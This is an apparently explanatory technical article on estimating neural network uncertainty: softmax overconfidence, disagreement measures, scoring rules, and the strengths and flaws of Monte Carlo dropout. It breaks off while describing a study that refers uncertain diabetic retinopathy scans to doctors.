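# Estimating neural network uncertainty from repeated runs, ensembles and unit ablation, and sending uncertain cases to people

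## What it means for a network to be uncertain, and how an estimate is scored

Uncertainty estimation for neural networks attaches a number to each prediction, meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. People use this number, the uncertainty estimate, to decide which predictions to act on. A hospital might accept the software's reading of scans with low estimates and pass the others to a doctor, a form of deferral. Estimates are needed because a network returns the same form of answer for every input, whether or not its training data held anything like it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a review of the field, warns that a model that is 95% confident in a wrong class gives false assurance, and people may not question its answer.

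### Softmax probabilities

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, arranged in layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and passes the result through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on labelled examples. In a classifier, the last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible class, and the softmax function turns these scores into numbers that are positive and add up to one:

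$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ for the input $x$, and $p_k(x)$ is its softmax probability. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A language model applies softmax to the scores of every entry in its vocabulary each time it produces a word or part of a word.

The formula depends only on the gaps between the scores, not on how much of the training data resembled $x$. A gap can be wide without good reason. For example, multiplying the three scores above by five raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.99 without any new evidence.

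Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network pushes the top softmax probability towards 1. ReLU networks are very common. Each ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, an input multiplied by an ever larger factor eventually stays in one region. There the scores change at different constant rates, so the gap between the top score and the rest grows without limit and the top softmax probability tends to 1. The proof requires only the mild condition that no two classes have exactly the same slopes within a region.

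The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so cannot be scaled up without limit. The experiments in the same paper matter more in practice. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as cats and aeroplanes. The network misclassified 8.9% of new CIFAR-10 photographs and gave its chosen class an average probability of 94.9%. The average was still 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and 82.5% on images of smoothed random noise. Scaling up random noise by a median factor of 8.1 was enough to raise the probability to 99.9%. The scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but when the researchers forced the pixels back into the permitted range, the network still gave its chosen class a probability above 95% on 99.9% of the resulting images.

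Hein and colleagues point out that rescaling the softmax output afterwards does not fix this, because the gap in scores outgrows any fixed rescaling. They instead trained the network with a penalty on confident answers to noise images and to the worst cases near them. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, but it stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training set. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a guarantee by adding an extra class whose probability comes to dominate as the input moves away from the data. This helps with inputs far from the data, but many serious errors happen on inputs that look fairly ordinary.

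### What can be varied

Another approach is to change something other than the input and watch whether the answer changes with it. There are three obvious candidates.

- **The run.** The trained network and the input stay fixed, and the computation repeats with some randomness in it. Language models come with such randomness built in, since they usually pick each word by a random draw from the softmax probabilities.
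- **The trained model.** Several networks, trained separately from different random starting points, receive the same input. Together they form a deep ensemble.
- **The active units.** In unit ablation, the experimenter switches off chosen or random parts of one trained network and compares the output with and without them.

The categories overlap. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, for example, varies the run by switching off a new random selection of units each time.

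Repeated runs, ensembles and unit ablation each yield a set of predictions for one input. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that how to produce this set and how to summarise it are largely separate choices, so most summaries work with most methods. In the usual Bayesian account, many different settings of the weights would fit the training data about equally well, and each prediction comes from one of them. If plausible settings give different predictions for an input, the training data did not determine the answer. Agreement does not show that the data did determine it, because networks can share a mistake, and no summary of their disagreement can reveal it.

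### Variance, entropy and mutual information

Suppose there are $M$ predictions, and prediction $m$ gives class $c$ the probability $p_m(c)$. Write $\bar p(c)$ for the average over all $M$. The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of the probability of one class:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m(c)-\bar p(c)\big)^2$$

Predictive entropy looks only at the averaged prediction and measures how spread out it is over the possible answers:

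$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p(c)\,\log_2 \bar p(c)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 0 bits when one answer has probability 1, and of 1 bit at fifty-fifty. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions:

$$\text{mutual information} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

It is high when each prediction is confident but the predictions contradict one another. Five models answering one yes-or-no question show how the measures differ.

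| Probability of "yes" from five models | Average | Variance | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.13 |

Neither the average nor the predictive entropy distinguishes these cases. Mutual information separates the unanimous models from the contradictory ones as sharply as it can, but it is rather low for the mixed group, whose members range from 0.3 to 0.9.

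When the output is a quantity rather than a class, each network can predict a mean and a variance. The total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means. The second term measures how much the networks disagree, as mutual information does for classes.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers usually describe the contrast between unanimous and contradictory models with the terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 stays ambiguous however many smudged digits the training set contains. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. On the standard reading, average entropy measures the aleatoric part, mutual information the epistemic part, and predictive entropy the total. *Rethinking Aleatoric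 and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) traces the popularity of this reading to work from 2016 and 2017, which borrowed formulas from research on choosing what data to collect next.

The border between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the set-up. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard example, in which two classes overlap when the model is given one measurement but may separate cleanly when it is given a second. If they do, what looked like noise was due to a missing measurement. Most researchers accept this, but they disagree about whether the formulas measure the two kinds at all, even when the set-up is fixed.

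Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that conditional entropy and mutual information do not properly measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If a model treats every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, one would expect its uncertainty to be almost wholly epistemic, but the formulas give 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.72 of aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when half the belief sits on exactly 0 and half on exactly 1, and a model in that state has already ruled out everything in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. They also object to adding the two parts together, because the true noise in the data is unknown and the aleatoric figure is therefore an average over the model's current beliefs,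 which changes as those beliefs change.

Their experiments support this. With ten-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, and measures scaled from 0 to 1, the aleatoric estimate fell from 0.71 when the networks trained on 1% of the data to about 0.05 when they trained on all of it, although the photographs were no clearer. The estimates also depended on how the predictions were produced. When Wimmer and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits to three pixels by three, the ensemble gave an aleatoric estimate of 0.53 and an epistemic estimate of 0.01. On the same task, a Laplace approximation, which makes its predictions using a bell curve fitted around the weights of one trained network, gave 0.39 and 0.31.

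The 2022 paper also states that mutual information can fail to rise when belief spreads out more widely around the same average, but this looks mistaken, because its example moves the average from 0.7 to 0.5. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, who all worked on the 2022 paper, show that for a family of measures that includes mutual information, more spread around the same average never lowers measured epistemic uncertainty. The objection about complete ignorance still stands, and it applies to variance too. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts a variance-based split on the ground that it escapes these problems. Variance does avoid one of them, since it stays the same when a belief shifts along the scale without changing shape. But it still rates complete ignorance as less uncertain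 than a belief divided equally between 0 and 1, because a belief spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 0.083, while the divided belief has a variance of 0.25.

Defenders of mutual information can reply that it has a definite meaning and was never meant to measure ignorance in the everyday sense. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the drop in uncertainty about the label that would come from learning the model's true parameters. Bickford Smith and colleagues regard it as an estimate, sometimes a very poor one, of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They still think it helps in choosing the next examples to label, because it approximates how much those examples would teach the model about its parameters in the short run. In tests by Hofman and colleagues, it was the best of the measures compared at detecting inputs from outside the training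 distribution.

For deferral, however, *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports that a model allowed to abstain does best when it abstains on the cases with the highest total uncertainty, rather than the highest epistemic uncertainty. In the five-model example, if the averaged probability of 0.6 is about right, answering "yes" will be wrong four times in ten, whether the models agreed on 0.6 or split three to two. With only two classes, the usual measures of total uncertainty put cases in the same order, because each depends only on how far the average is from one half. With more classes, Hofman and colleagues find that the measure should match the kind of error that counts. If all that matters is whether the answer is right or wrong, the measure should be one minus the highest averaged probability. The dispute over the two components therefore matters much less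 for choosing which answers to check than for explaining why a model is unsure.

### Scoring an estimate

There is no reference value for how uncertain a network should have been about a given image, so researchers test an estimate against something they can check, usually whether the network's answer was right. When the answer is free text, they must also decide what counts as right. Requiring an exact match with a reference answer marks some correct paraphrases wrong, which changes the uncertainty estimate's score.

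To illustrate the main scores, suppose a network gives ten answers with probabilities of 0.90, 0.91 and so on up to 0.99. The answers at 0.90 and 0.92 are wrong and the rest are right. Each answer's uncertainty estimate is one minus its probability.

**Calibration** is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by stated probability and finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of right answers. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. With a single bin from 90% to 100%, the average stated probability in the example is 94.5% and the share of right answers is 80%, so the error is 14.5 percentage points. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result depends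 on where the bins fall.

**Error AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty estimate than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Two wrong and eight right answers make sixteen pairs. Fifteen are in the correct order, and the exception is the wrong answer at 0.92, which looks less uncertain than the right answer at 0.91. The error AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94.

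**The risk-coverage curve** shows how the error rate on the cases a system decides itself changes as it defers more of the uncertain ones to someone else. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself. If two of ten answers are wrong, the error rate at full coverage is 20%. In this example, deferring the most uncertain answer, which is wrong, lowers the error rate to 11%. Deferring the next one raises it to 12.5%, because that answer was right. Deferring a third, which is wrong, lowers it to zero.

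**The prediction rejection ratio** condenses this curve into one number by comparing it with two others: the curve from deferring cases at random, and the curve from deferring every wrong answer first. If $A$ is the area under a risk-coverage curve, then

$$\text{prediction rejection ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{perfect}}}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and one worse than random scores below 0. In the example, the error rate averaged over the ten possible levels of coverage is 4.36% for the estimate, 20% for random deferral and 3.11% for perfect deferral, so the ratio is 0.93.

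This estimate therefore does very well on the two ranking scores but poorly on calibration. The opposite can happen too. A network that attached 0.80 to all ten answers would be perfectly calibrated, since eight of the ten are right, but its error AUROC would be 0.5. Liang and colleagues explain that ranking depends on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. They note that researchers often report one as if it were the other. Of the 146 papers in their survey that tested uncertainty estimates for language models against correctness, 81 reported only ranking scores.

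A deferral threshold depends mainly on how well the stated probabilities rank the cases. If doctors have time for three cases in ten, the hospital in the example can send them the three with the lowest stated probabilities and catch both errors, even though the figures were inflated. The hospital can set the cut-off by testing it on past cases with known answers. Calibration becomes necessary when the threshold is itself a probability. A rule to defer every answer below 90% would defer nothing here and miss both errors. A rule that weighs the expected harm of an error against the time a doctor would spend on the case also needs calibrated probabilities, because it uses the stated probability to calculate that harm.

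Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. An engineer can use a set of labelled cases to adjust the stated probabilities so that they better match how often the network is right. If the adjustment keeps the probabilities in the same order, the ranking does not change. This also means that such an adjustment cannot fix a poor ranking, because it cannot move a wrong answer from the safe cases to the doubtful ones. The adjustment works only for data like those used to make it. Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that calibrated networks can remain confidently wrong under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. Similarly, a cut-off chosen on last year's scans may not suit scans that differ from them.

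Error AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so a network that is wrong once in five answers and one that is wrong once in a thousand can both score 0.94. It also averages over every possible cut-off, while a clinic uses only one. To learn how many errors will go unreviewed at a given workload, the clinic has to read the risk-coverage curve at that point.

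## Leaving dropout on at prediction time

Monte Carlo dropout is one of the ways to get several predictions for the same input that take the least computation, because it needs only one trained network. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, named the method and justified it mathematically. Other researchers had already averaged repeated dropout runs to improve predictions, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed using the spread of those runs to estimate uncertainty. They suggested that a system could then pass uncertain inputs to a person, for instance when a post office sorts letters by zip code.

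### From dropout to MC dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. Each time a training example goes through the network, the program sets a different random selection of units to zero. Since any unit may be missing, the network cannot depend on a few finely tuned combinations of units that happen to fit the training examples, and this reduces overfitting. After training, engineers normally switch dropout off and scale the weights down slightly, because all the units are now active. The network then gives the same answer every time for the same input.

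MC dropout skips that last step:

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
2. For a new input, draw a random mask, which is a list of the units to set to zero, and compute the output.
3. Repeat with fresh masks until there are $T$ outputs. Each repetition is a forward pass.
4. Take the average output as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty estimate.

For a network that predicts a single number, the formulas are

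$$\bar y = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t \qquad\qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^2 - \bar y^2$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the output of pass $t$, and the last two terms together are the sample variance of the $T$ outputs. The model precision $\tau$ is one divided by the variance of the noise in the data. If four passes give 4, 5, 5 and 6, the prediction is 5 and the sample variance is 0.5. With a precision of 4, the total variance is 0.75. The sample variance represents epistemic uncertainty, and $1/\tau$ represents aleatoric uncertainty.

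Gal and Ghahramani derive the precision from the training settings:

$$\tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

- $p$ is the probability that a unit stays on, so the dropout rate is $1-p$.
- $l$ is the prior length-scale, an assumption about how quickly the function varies. A short length-scale allows more erratic functions.
- $N$ is the number of training examples.
- $\lambda$ is the weight decay, the strength of a penalty on large weights during training.

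With $p = 0.9$, $l = 1$, $N = 200$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the precision is 2.25 and the noise variance is 0.44. In their benchmark tests, Gal and Ghahramani instead fixed the length-scale, searched for the precision that gave the best predictions on held-out data, and used the identity to calculate the weight decay.

The noise term $1/\tau$ is the same for every input, so it affects calibration but not the ranking of cases, which depends only on the spread across passes.

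Classification has no separate noise term, and the user computes predictive entropy, mutual information or variance from the softmax probabilities of the passes. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), for example, uses the variance.

### Why dropout training can count as Bayesian inference

A Bayesian treatment of a neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights. Training data turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to the settings that fit the data. The prediction is an average over the posterior. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so researchers use approximations. In variational inference, they choose a simpler family of distributions and pick the member closest to the posterior. They measure closeness with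 the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a family that reproduces dropout. Each layer has a matrix of learned weights, and a random draw sets some of its columns to zero, which is the same as dropping the units that feed them. One draw from this distribution, called $q$, is therefore the network under one dropout mask. Finding the closest member of the family means minimising

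$$-\int q(\omega)\,\log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\,d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

where $\omega$ stands for all the weights, $X$ and $Y$ for the training inputs and their correct answers, and $p(\omega)$ for the prior.

The first term is small when networks drawn from $q$ predict the training answers well. Its integral covers every possible mask, but dropout training already gives an unbiased estimate of it by using a single random mask for each training example. The second term keeps $q$ close to the prior. After some approximation, it becomes a penalty on squared weights, which is weight decay. The sum therefore has the same form as the ordinary training objective for a network with dropout and weight decay. On this reading, training such a network fits an approximate posterior, so anyone with an already trained network can draw from that posterior by leaving dropout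 on at prediction time.

Gal and Ghahramani approximate a deep Gaussian process, which stacks several Gaussian processes in layers. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its covariance function sets how closely the outputs at two inputs should agree, usually less closely the further apart the inputs are. The equivalence assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but many practical networks have it only near the output.

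Ghahramani later co-wrote a critique of the derivation, *Variational Bayesian dropout pitfalls and fixes* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018), which found the objective ill-defined. Dropout places all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, while the true posterior spreads over a continuum. The dropout distribution is therefore singular relative to the posterior, and the KL divergence between them is infinite. The derivation still explains where the method comes from, but it does not guarantee that the spread of predictions resembles the posterior's, so the resemblance has to be tested.

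### Carbon dioxide and a rotated digit

Gal and Ghahramani's best-known demonstration uses about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. The measurements rise over the years and follow a regular seasonal cycle. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the record, then used them to predict values well beyond it. They set the dropout rate to 0.1 or 0.2 and calculated the intervals from 1,000 passes.

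With dropout switched off as usual, a five-layer ReLU network predicted 0 at a point far from the data and gave no indication of uncertainty. The researchers had centred the data, so 0 was the average of the series, not a sensible continuation of it. With dropout left on (MC dropout), the same network also predicted badly there, but its interval widened with distance from the data, much as a Gaussian process's did. None of the models continued the seasonal cycle.

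The widening depended on the type of unit. When Gal and Ghahramani replaced ReLU with tanh, a function that levels off for large inputs, the spread stayed bounded, and they had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible. They explain that each type of unit corresponds to a different covariance function. Choosing tanh over ReLU, even for unrelated reasons, therefore changes how much uncertainty the system reports far from its data. The experiment shows that the spread can grow outside the training range, but it covers only one series and does not measure how well the spread tracks the size of the error.

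For classification, they trained LeNet, an early image-recognition network, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They applied dropout only before the last layer, at a rate of 0.5. They then showed the network twelve images of a digit 1, each rotated a little further, and ran 100 passes on each. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the first image, class 1 scored well above the other classes in every pass. On the middle images, the ranges of scores overlapped, and the softmax probability of the winning class could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. A single pass might have returned "5" with a high probability, even though that probability varied widely between passes.

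This demonstration clearly shows how the mechanism works on an ambiguous image, but it uses a single digit that the researchers rotated on purpose. They did not count how often a wide spread accompanied a wrong answer across the test set, so the demonstration gives no AUROC for detecting errors. Later studies did this on medical images.

For numerical evidence, Gal and Ghahramani compared MC dropout with two specialised Bayesian methods on ten standard regression datasets. They measured log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to the values that occurred. MC dropout had the best average score on every dataset. On the Boston house-price data it scored −2.46, against −2.57 for the better of the other two methods. The same network without dropout scored −2.59, so dropout contributed to the result. However, log-likelihood also improves with a more accurate average prediction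 and a well-chosen noise level, so a better score need not mean that the spread of predictions was larger where the errors were.

### The dropout rate and the evidence

Gal and Ghahramani also used dropout to guide a simulated agent that collected rewards in a small two-dimensional world. The agent chose each move from a single random pass, so it explored more when the passes disagreed. Its average reward rose above 1 within 25 batches of training, while a standard agent took 175 batches. After about 1,000 batches it seemed to stop improving, because the dropout masks still produced random moves.

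An agent with good uncertainty estimates should become less uncertain as it gains experience. In 2016 Ian Osband objected that dropout with a fixed rate has no mechanism for this. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) formalised the objection in a lemma that the dropout distribution does not change when every training example is duplicated, even a thousand times. Training minimises an average loss, and copying the whole dataset does not change that average, so the best weights and the spread of the distribution stay the same.

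For example, suppose a network has a single unit and outputs $w$ when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and the correct answer is always 1. Without weight decay, training sets $w$ to 1. At a dropout rate of 10%, on average nine passes in ten give 1 and the rest give 0, so the standard deviation is 0.3, whether there were ten training examples or ten million. At a rate of 50%, it is 0.5. If a hundred such units shared the task at the 10% rate, the effects of dropping individual units would partly cancel, and the standard deviation would be about 0.03. It would depend on the number of units and the dropout rate, but still not on the number of training examples.

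Osband and colleagues concede that their lemma is "somewhat contrived". It also holds the weight decay fixed, whereas the identity for $\tau$ requires weight decay to fall as the dataset grows. But the objection about weight decay does not apply to the one-unit network, which had none.

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion. The researchers fitted a model with ten weights to noisy data from a function that the model could represent exactly. Each weight could be on or off, so MC dropout spread all its probability over 1,024 possible functions. The true function was not among them and therefore had a probability of zero. The positions of the 1,024 functions are determined by a single set of fitted weights, and Le Folgoc and colleagues call the resulting pattern a design artefact. The exact posterior was known in this case, and its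 KL divergence from the dropout distribution was infinite, compared with 0.84 to 4.25 for several bell-shaped approximations.

Requiring a nonzero probability for the exact truth is a harsh test. Any finite collection of networks would fail it, including a deep ensemble, yet could still give useful intervals. The complaint about the dropout rate is more serious. At a rate of 0 the spread vanishes, and at a rate of 1 every output ignores the input. The user picks a value in between, often the one with the best accuracy, but that value does not necessarily produce a spread of the right size. For example, *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) tested a range of rates, found that accuracy peaked between 8% and 18%, and chose 12.5%.

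In the carbon dioxide experiment, however, tanh networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had different spreads early in training but almost the same spread by the end, because the weights can adapt to the rate. This adaptation is limited. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) explain in *Concrete Dropout* that at a fixed rate a network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, but it needs large enough weights to fit the data. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, also reports that for a network of a given size, a lower dropout rate gives less predicted uncertainty.

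Gal and colleagues' answer is to learn the rate from the data. When the rate is free to vary, the variational objective gains a term that pushes it towards 0.5, where the masks are most random. This term is divided by the number of examples, so its influence fades as data accumulate and the pressure to fit the data drives the rate down. The remaining difficulty is that ordinary training needs smooth changes, and a unit that is either on or off does not change smoothly. Gal and colleagues replace the on-off switch with a number between 0 and 1:

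$$\tilde z = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{s}\Big[\log\frac{r}{1-r} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big]\right)$$

Here $r$ is the dropout rate, $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the sigmoid function maps any number into that range. A value of $\tilde z$ near 1 means the unit is off. When the constant $s$ is small, nearly all values fall close to 0 or 1, but $\tilde z$ still varies smoothly with $r$, so training can adjust the rate along with the weights.

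In a test on points scattered around a straight line, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 training points and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. As the rates fell, the spread across passes shrank, while the estimated noise approached its true value. This largely answers the duplication objection. The practical gains were mixed. On a task of labelling road scenes, calibration improved and accuracy rose slightly. On eight of nine regression datasets, dropout with a learned rate had a lower (worse) log-likelihood than ordinary dropout. After a further step to fit the noise level, it did better on four and worse on five, though on one of those five the difference was very small.

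Osband and colleagues accept that learning the dropout rate improves the approximation, but point out that nothing guarantees how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference, or how quickly. A more basic limit is that the method learns one rate per layer and applies it to every input. A lower rate can shrink the spread of predictions everywhere as data accumulate, but it does not identify the inputs about which the data provide no information.

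### A gap in the data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this on data from a known one-dimensional curve, a sine wave plus a random quadratic. They removed every training point between −0.5 and 0.5. A good method should be less certain inside this gap than on either side of it, because many different curves could fit there.

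The experiment compared a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network and MC dropout on 15, 50 and 150 training points. The Bayesian network's weights were sampled from the posterior with a slow but accurate algorithm. MC dropout used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. All three methods fitted the curve better as the training set grew. The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while dropout's interval stayed about equally wide everywhere. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 made dropout's interval wider overall but did not make it bulge in the gap.

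The same thing happened in two dimensions, when Djupskås and colleagues removed a disc from the training data and put rapid oscillations inside it. They trained the dropout network on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500, which gave the two a similar fit outside the disc. Inside the disc, the network's errors were large, but its variance was the same as elsewhere. Someone using that variance to choose which predictions to check would have had no reason to pick those in the disc.

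Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, had already proved part of the reason. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and dropout on that layer, the variance of the output is

$$\text{variance}(x) = \sum_i \text{Var}(w_i)\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$ and $w_i$ is its randomly dropped output weight. Each $a_i(x)$ is a straight-line function of $x$, so each squared term is flat on one side and curves upwards on the other. Adding such terms always gives a convex function, and a convex function cannot be higher in the middle of an interval than at both of its ends. If the spread is small on each side of a gap, it must be small inside the gap too. No choice of dropout rate, training method or prior can change that.

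The proof does not cover Djupskås and colleagues' network, which had two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues showed that two layers are enough, in principle, for dropout to produce almost any pattern of variance, but training did not produce such patterns in their experiments. Between two clusters of data, dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times smaller than that of exact inference, and adding layers did not help. When they started networks from weights that gave wider uncertainty between the clusters, further training removed the widening, which suggests that the training objective is part of the cause.

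They found practical consequences on a ship propulsion dataset with 14 input variables. They started each model with five labelled examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the example with the highest variance. With a Gaussian process, this method cut the test error from 0.12 under random selection to 0.04. With one-layer MC dropout, it raised the error from 0.22 under random selection to 0.69. Deeper dropout networks did better, and a three-layer one improved on random selection by about 10%.

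Djupskås and colleagues restored much of the interval's missing width by training the network several times from different random seeds and pooling the predictions. The networks' predictions agreed where there were data and differed in the gap. The pooled interval was even closer to the Bayesian intervals when the networks were trained without dropout. This is essentially a deep ensemble, which requires several training runs.

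The 2025 experiment is small. It relies mostly on plots of the intervals, uses a fixed dropout rate, and compares ReLU units in the dropout network with tanh units in the Bayesian one. The paper says more experiments are needed before the method is rejected outright. But the result agrees with Foong and colleagues' theory and tests, so the flat interval is unlikely to be specific to one set-up. The carbon dioxide result does not contradict it. Extrapolating far beyond the data with ReLU units makes the values inside the network grow, so dropping some of them changes the output more. Inside a gap the values need not grow, and the method has no other way to detect that data are missing. MC dropout is therefore better suited to finding inputs near the border between two classes, like the rotated digit, than to finding inputs unlike anything in the training set.

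### What repeated passes cost

MC dropout adds no computation to training if the network would have used dropout anyway. At prediction time, however, $T$ passes take $T$ times as much computation as one. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run in parallel, so the answer takes no longer to arrive, but the total computation is the same. If dropout occurs only near the output, as in their digit network, the earlier layers give the same result on every pass and need to run only once.

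They used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the average. The spread is harder to estimate. If the outputs are roughly bell-shaped, an estimated standard deviation has a typical relative error of 24% with 10 passes, 7% with 100 and 2% with 1,000. Ten passes may be enough to separate very stable inputs from very unstable ones, but they will often rank cases near a deferral threshold in the wrong order.

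Some researchers avoid the repeated runs by training a second model to predict the spread. In *Dropout Prediction Variation Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the spread over 100 dropout passes on each of a set of examples, then trained a small side network to predict it from the values of the main network's units in a single ordinary pass. The side network accounted for about 94% of the variation in the spread on a dataset of advertisement clicks and 85% to 95% on film ratings, depending on the dropout rate, but only 46% to 57% on handwritten digits. Most digits had a tiny spread and a few had a very large one, which makes the spread hard to predict. Yu and colleagues also sorted the examples into five equal groups by spread, at a dropout rate of 0.1. The most uncertain group matters most for deferral, and the side network correctly identified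 92% of that group for clicks but only 51% for digits.

Accuracy also fell when the main network had been trained without dropout and the spread came from a separate dropout network. When film ratings were predicted as numbers, the share of variation explained fell to between 58% and 77%. This matters because, as Yu and colleagues note, many companies omit dropout from their production models to improve accuracy.

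In *FoMo-X*, Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a pretrained model that looks for outliers in tables of data. They left the model unchanged and attached a small output layer, which they trained on 400,000 synthetic datasets to predict the spread of 10 dropout passes. On new synthetic data, the layer's ranking of cases had a correlation of nearly 99% with the ranking by actual dropout spread. The correlation was above 90% on most of 47 real datasets. The layer added less than 1% to the running time.

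These figures measure agreement with dropout, not with the errors. If the dropout spread stays flat across a gap, a one-pass copy of it will too. In other experiments, Klüttermann and colleagues trained a similar layer to estimate how well the outlier detector was doing on each dataset. Its estimates had a correlation of about 0.95 with the detector's actual performance on synthetic data but −0.01 on the real datasets, which suggests that predicting performance itself is harder.

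## Referring uncertain eye scans to a doctor

*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) reports an early large test of whether MC dropout can identify a network's wrong answers on photographs of the retina. It simulates a screening programme in which the network refers its least certain scans to a doctor and decides the rest itself.

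The task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It is one of the leading causes of blindness among working-age people in developed countries. Early detection can prevent loss of sight, but reading every photograph by hand takes a long time.

The images came from a public competition on the website Kaggle, with 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing. Clinicians had graded each image from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced form), and about 73% of the images had grade 0. Leibig and colleagues trained one network to detect mild or worse disease and another to detect moderate or worse disease. They also tested both on 1,200 images from Messidor, a separate collection they had not used for training.

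### The referral curve

For each test scan, the researchers used the average disease probability over repeated dropout runs as the prediction and the standard deviation as the uncertainty estimate. One scan had an average of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14, and the network correctly called it healthy. Another had an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27, and the network wrongly called it diseased. The researchers then sorted the scans by standard deviation, removed the most uncertain ones and scored the predictions for the rest. As a control, they removed the same number of scans at random.

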